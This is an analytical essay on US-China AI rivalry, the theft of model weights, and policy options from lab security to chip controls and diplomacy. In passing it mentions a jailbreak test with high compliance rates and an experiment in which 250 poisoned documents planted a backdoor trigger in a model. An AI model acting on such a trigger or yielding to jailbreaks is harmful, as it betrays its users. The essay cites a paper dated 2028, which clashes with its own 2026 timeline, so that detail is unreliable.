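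Anthropic's *2028* paper is mostly about which country has the best AI, and theft is only part of that. It argues that the governments where the most capable systems are built will shape the rules for using them. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. A close race would also push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly. With a US lead of 12 to 24 months, a dangerous ability that appeared in America in 2028 would not reach China until 2029 or 2030, which would leave time to prepare.

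To support its worry about safety, Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites CAISI's test of a common jailbreak, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the time well, and American labs are also racing each other. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is some evidence that a leading company will give up time for safety and security. The paper makes three recommendations, on chips, distillation and exports of American AI, but does not recommend that labs protect their weights better. This is a strange omission, since a longer lead would make the weights more worth stealing.

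Mahmood wants Congress to let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for every large AI developer. A law passed for 2026 already directs the Pentagon to write such standards, but it sets no deadline and covers only the Pentagon's own contractors. He also proposes voluntary exercises in which the National Security Agency would attack the labs to find weaknesses, legal protection for employees who report security holes, and $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI, which has received $30 million in total since 2023. If a theft would do $100 billion of harm, spending $100 million a year would break even if it cut the annual chance of theft by a tenth of a percentage point.

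His account of the threat is less careful than his proposals. He argues that Chinese models could hardly stay a steady few months behind American ones without copying them. But the gap has varied between four and 14 months, and labs that read the same research would tend to follow one another even without copying. He also told the committee that Linwei Ding's thefts from Google began with an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers, but a judge has since thrown out Ding's espionage convictions.

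### The case for securing labs and leaving the rest open

A handful of companies own or rent the machines that hold the weights of the best American models. The government could require those companies to protect the weights without restricting chip sales, foreign students or the use of Chinese models. Such a rule would not need China's cooperation, and it would also guard against theft by Russia, criminal gangs and dishonest employees of any nationality.

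Secure labs are also harder to sabotage. Mahmood cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to give a model with 13 billion weights a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. A break-even calculation that counts only theft therefore undervalues lab security.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft of model weights could erase years of technological advantage and make racing worse, because a leader who expects theft has less reason to slow down. It recommends building protection for the weights into the hardware.

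Industry prefers a lighter approach. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) recommended to Congress that frontier AI be secured by building on established practices such as access controls, constant monitoring and hiring people to attempt break-ins. He also asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share without breaking antitrust law. He is right that labs should do the basics first, but these alone would not stop the best state hackers.

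This position's main weakness is that it does little about China's own progress. Even if a lab is perfectly secure, Chinese companies can still copy some of its model's abilities through distillation, and they would keep improving without theft or distillation. Anyone who fears Chinese AI in general, and not just stolen American AI, will want more than lab security.

### The case for selling chips and sharing models

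Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and White House adviser David Sacks says it wins if the world runs on American technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links this view to doubts that human-level AI is close. If no lab is about to gain a decisive advantage, a few months' lead matters less than having customers everywhere, and restrictions give those customers to Chinese suppliers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that American efforts to slow China have disrupted global supply chains and held back international work on AI safety.

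The case for open models is similar. Nobody needs to steal a published model, and thousands of outside researchers can study it and find its flaws.

Recent events have weakened the argument for chip sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows them to buy, because they were building their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Offering the chips has evidently not kept China dependent on them. Open models also carry a risk. As Meserole points out, when a lab publishes a distilled model, criminals everywhere get its abilities without the original's safeguards. And if forecasts of AI that can replace top researchers by 2027 are right, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

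### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, thinks the premise behind the threat is exaggerated. In an article in The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that China is not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. China's leaders have not made AGI a national goal, and many of their advisers doubt that it is near. Beijing mostly wants companies to use AI to raise productivity. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the real race is between American companies, which use the fear of China to resist regulation.

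Transformer's article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and that its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government has not gathered the country's chips into one project, as a serious state effort would require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

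Talk of an AI race may also be self-fulfilling. In 2025 the White House published an AI plan whose opening line describes a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race could end with China in front, start a war, or leave both countries with AI that nobody can control. War could come from miscalculation, because AI is harder to count than missiles and each side might think it was winning. An earlier paper by two of them, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argues that cooperation also serves the aim of stopping a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, with less risk than racing.

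These arguments are stronger against racing than against protecting the labs, because China does not have to be racing towards AGI to want American models. Its spies and AI companies already go after American technology for ordinary military and commercial reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does lower the estimated harm of a theft, since a government that isn't seeking a decisive advantage is less likely to use a stolen model to get one. But intentions can change, and some heads of Chinese labs say openly that they want to build AGI.

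He also counts a cost that budgets leave out, which is the risk that a protective measure wrecks an agreement with China. If the agreement would be worth $200 billion, a 1% chance each year of wrecking it adds $2 billion to the measure's expected annual cost. If the $4 billion programme carried that risk, a theft would have to do $150 billion of harm, rather than $100 billion, to justify it. Sanctions or a ban on Chinese researchers might wreck talks, but guarding a data centre is unlikely to.

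### Who gains from the claim?

American labs are the most obvious beneficiaries, because their toughest competitors on price may lose customers if Washington treats cheap Chinese models as stolen goods. The labs also cite China to justify other requests. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

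Security agencies and defence contractors gain funding. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, repeatedly warned Congress and the public about China, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it sells more chips if Washington thinks the danger is small. Beijing gains if other countries believe the accusations are a pretext and the controls are useless. Anthropic says the people in China who call chip controls futile are mostly officials and state media, while executives at Chinese labs complain that they cannot get enough chips.

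A speaker's interest in a claim makes their word weaker evidence for it, but doesn't make the claim false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. A neutral expert would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from that expert should raise the analyst's estimate to 90%. A company that profits from the claim would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The company is still more likely to make the claim when it is true, so hearing it from the company should raise the estimate, but only to 60%.

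Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more trust. For example, Anthropic has said that it cannot stop the best state hackers. Transformer's article is a weaker example, because it criticises policies promoted by groups that its main funder has supported.

### Which measures hold up best?

The ranking below favours measures that make sense on most of these views, so that a government could adopt them without first deciding who is right about China.

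| Rank | Measure | Effect on theft | How far the views agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lab security | Makes weights and secrets harder to steal | No view gives a good reason to oppose it, but people disagree about how much research speed to give up |
| 2 | Insider controls | Make it harder for one employee to take secrets | Wide agreement, if the same rules apply to every nationality |
| 3 | Customer checks | Make distillation and covert use harder, but don't protect weights | Fairly wide agreement, with worries about privacy |
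| 4 | Chip controls | Don't prevent theft, but limit large-scale use of a stolen model | Sharp disagreement |
| 5 | Bans on foreign models | None | Reasonable for sensitive government systems, hard to defend elsewhere |
| 6 | Nationality bans | Might keep out a few spies, but drive away many researchers | Hard to defend on any view |

The cheapest security measures should come first, because they often achieve the most. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which asking people to report suspicious packages cut the risk of terrorism by 60%. Searching bags at the doors was expensive and annoying, and cut the risk by only 15%. For AI labs, the equivalent first steps are keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

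Each further security measure has less risk left to remove. If one $4 billion programme has cut the chance of theft from 10% to 6%, a second $4 billion programme that stops 40% of the remaining thefts cuts it to 3.6%, and breaks even only if a theft would do about $167 billion of harm. The most extreme security is therefore easiest to justify for models that could automate research, and hard to justify for a model that China will match within months.

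Chip controls need a different calculation because they reduce the harm of a theft rather than its probability. If the annual chance of theft is 10% and the controls cut the harm from $100 billion to $80 billion, they are worth $2 billion a year as protection against theft. That is not much for a policy that affects the whole chip industry. The main justification for the controls has to be that they slow Chinese AI as a whole, and people who don't fear Chinese AI in general have little reason to accept that justification.

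Bans on Chinese models rank fifth because they address a different danger, hidden flaws in software Americans use. Nationality bans rank last because they could make matters worse by sending researchers and their knowledge to China.

### Could an agreement with China do the job?

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, but they have not announced any talks about its theft. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet working by mid-November. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay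 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. If China kept that promise, a stolen model would be somewhat less dangerous. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

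Anthropic thinks talks with China go best when America has a large lead, while Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks pursuing a lead damages them. The events of 2026 give each view some support. Beijing kept talking after Washington accused six Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September and tightened its chip rules days before the Shenzhen meeting. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new safety limits because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is what Ó hÉigeartaigh warns about.

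A Chinese promise not to steal would be hard to rely on. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese break-ins, but the fall had begun before the deal. By 2018 American officials said China had broken the agreement. The agreement also didn't cover spying for national security, and either government could easily describe stealing a frontier model as that kind of spying.

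The United States is also making agreements without China. On 15 November it announced a declaration with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Singapore signed, but Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which have also become large importers of AI chips, did not. China's foreign ministry objected to what VOA paraphrased as "closed, exclusive groupings".

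*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a more ambitious alternative, an international system that includes China, sets safety standards, limits compute and checks that everyone complies. Opponents call this naive, because the first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage, which would tempt countries to cheat. Preventing cheating would also depend on lab security, because a country that stole the weights of a restricted model could get around the limits on training one. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that the same hardware that guards weights could let each side verify where the other's models are running.
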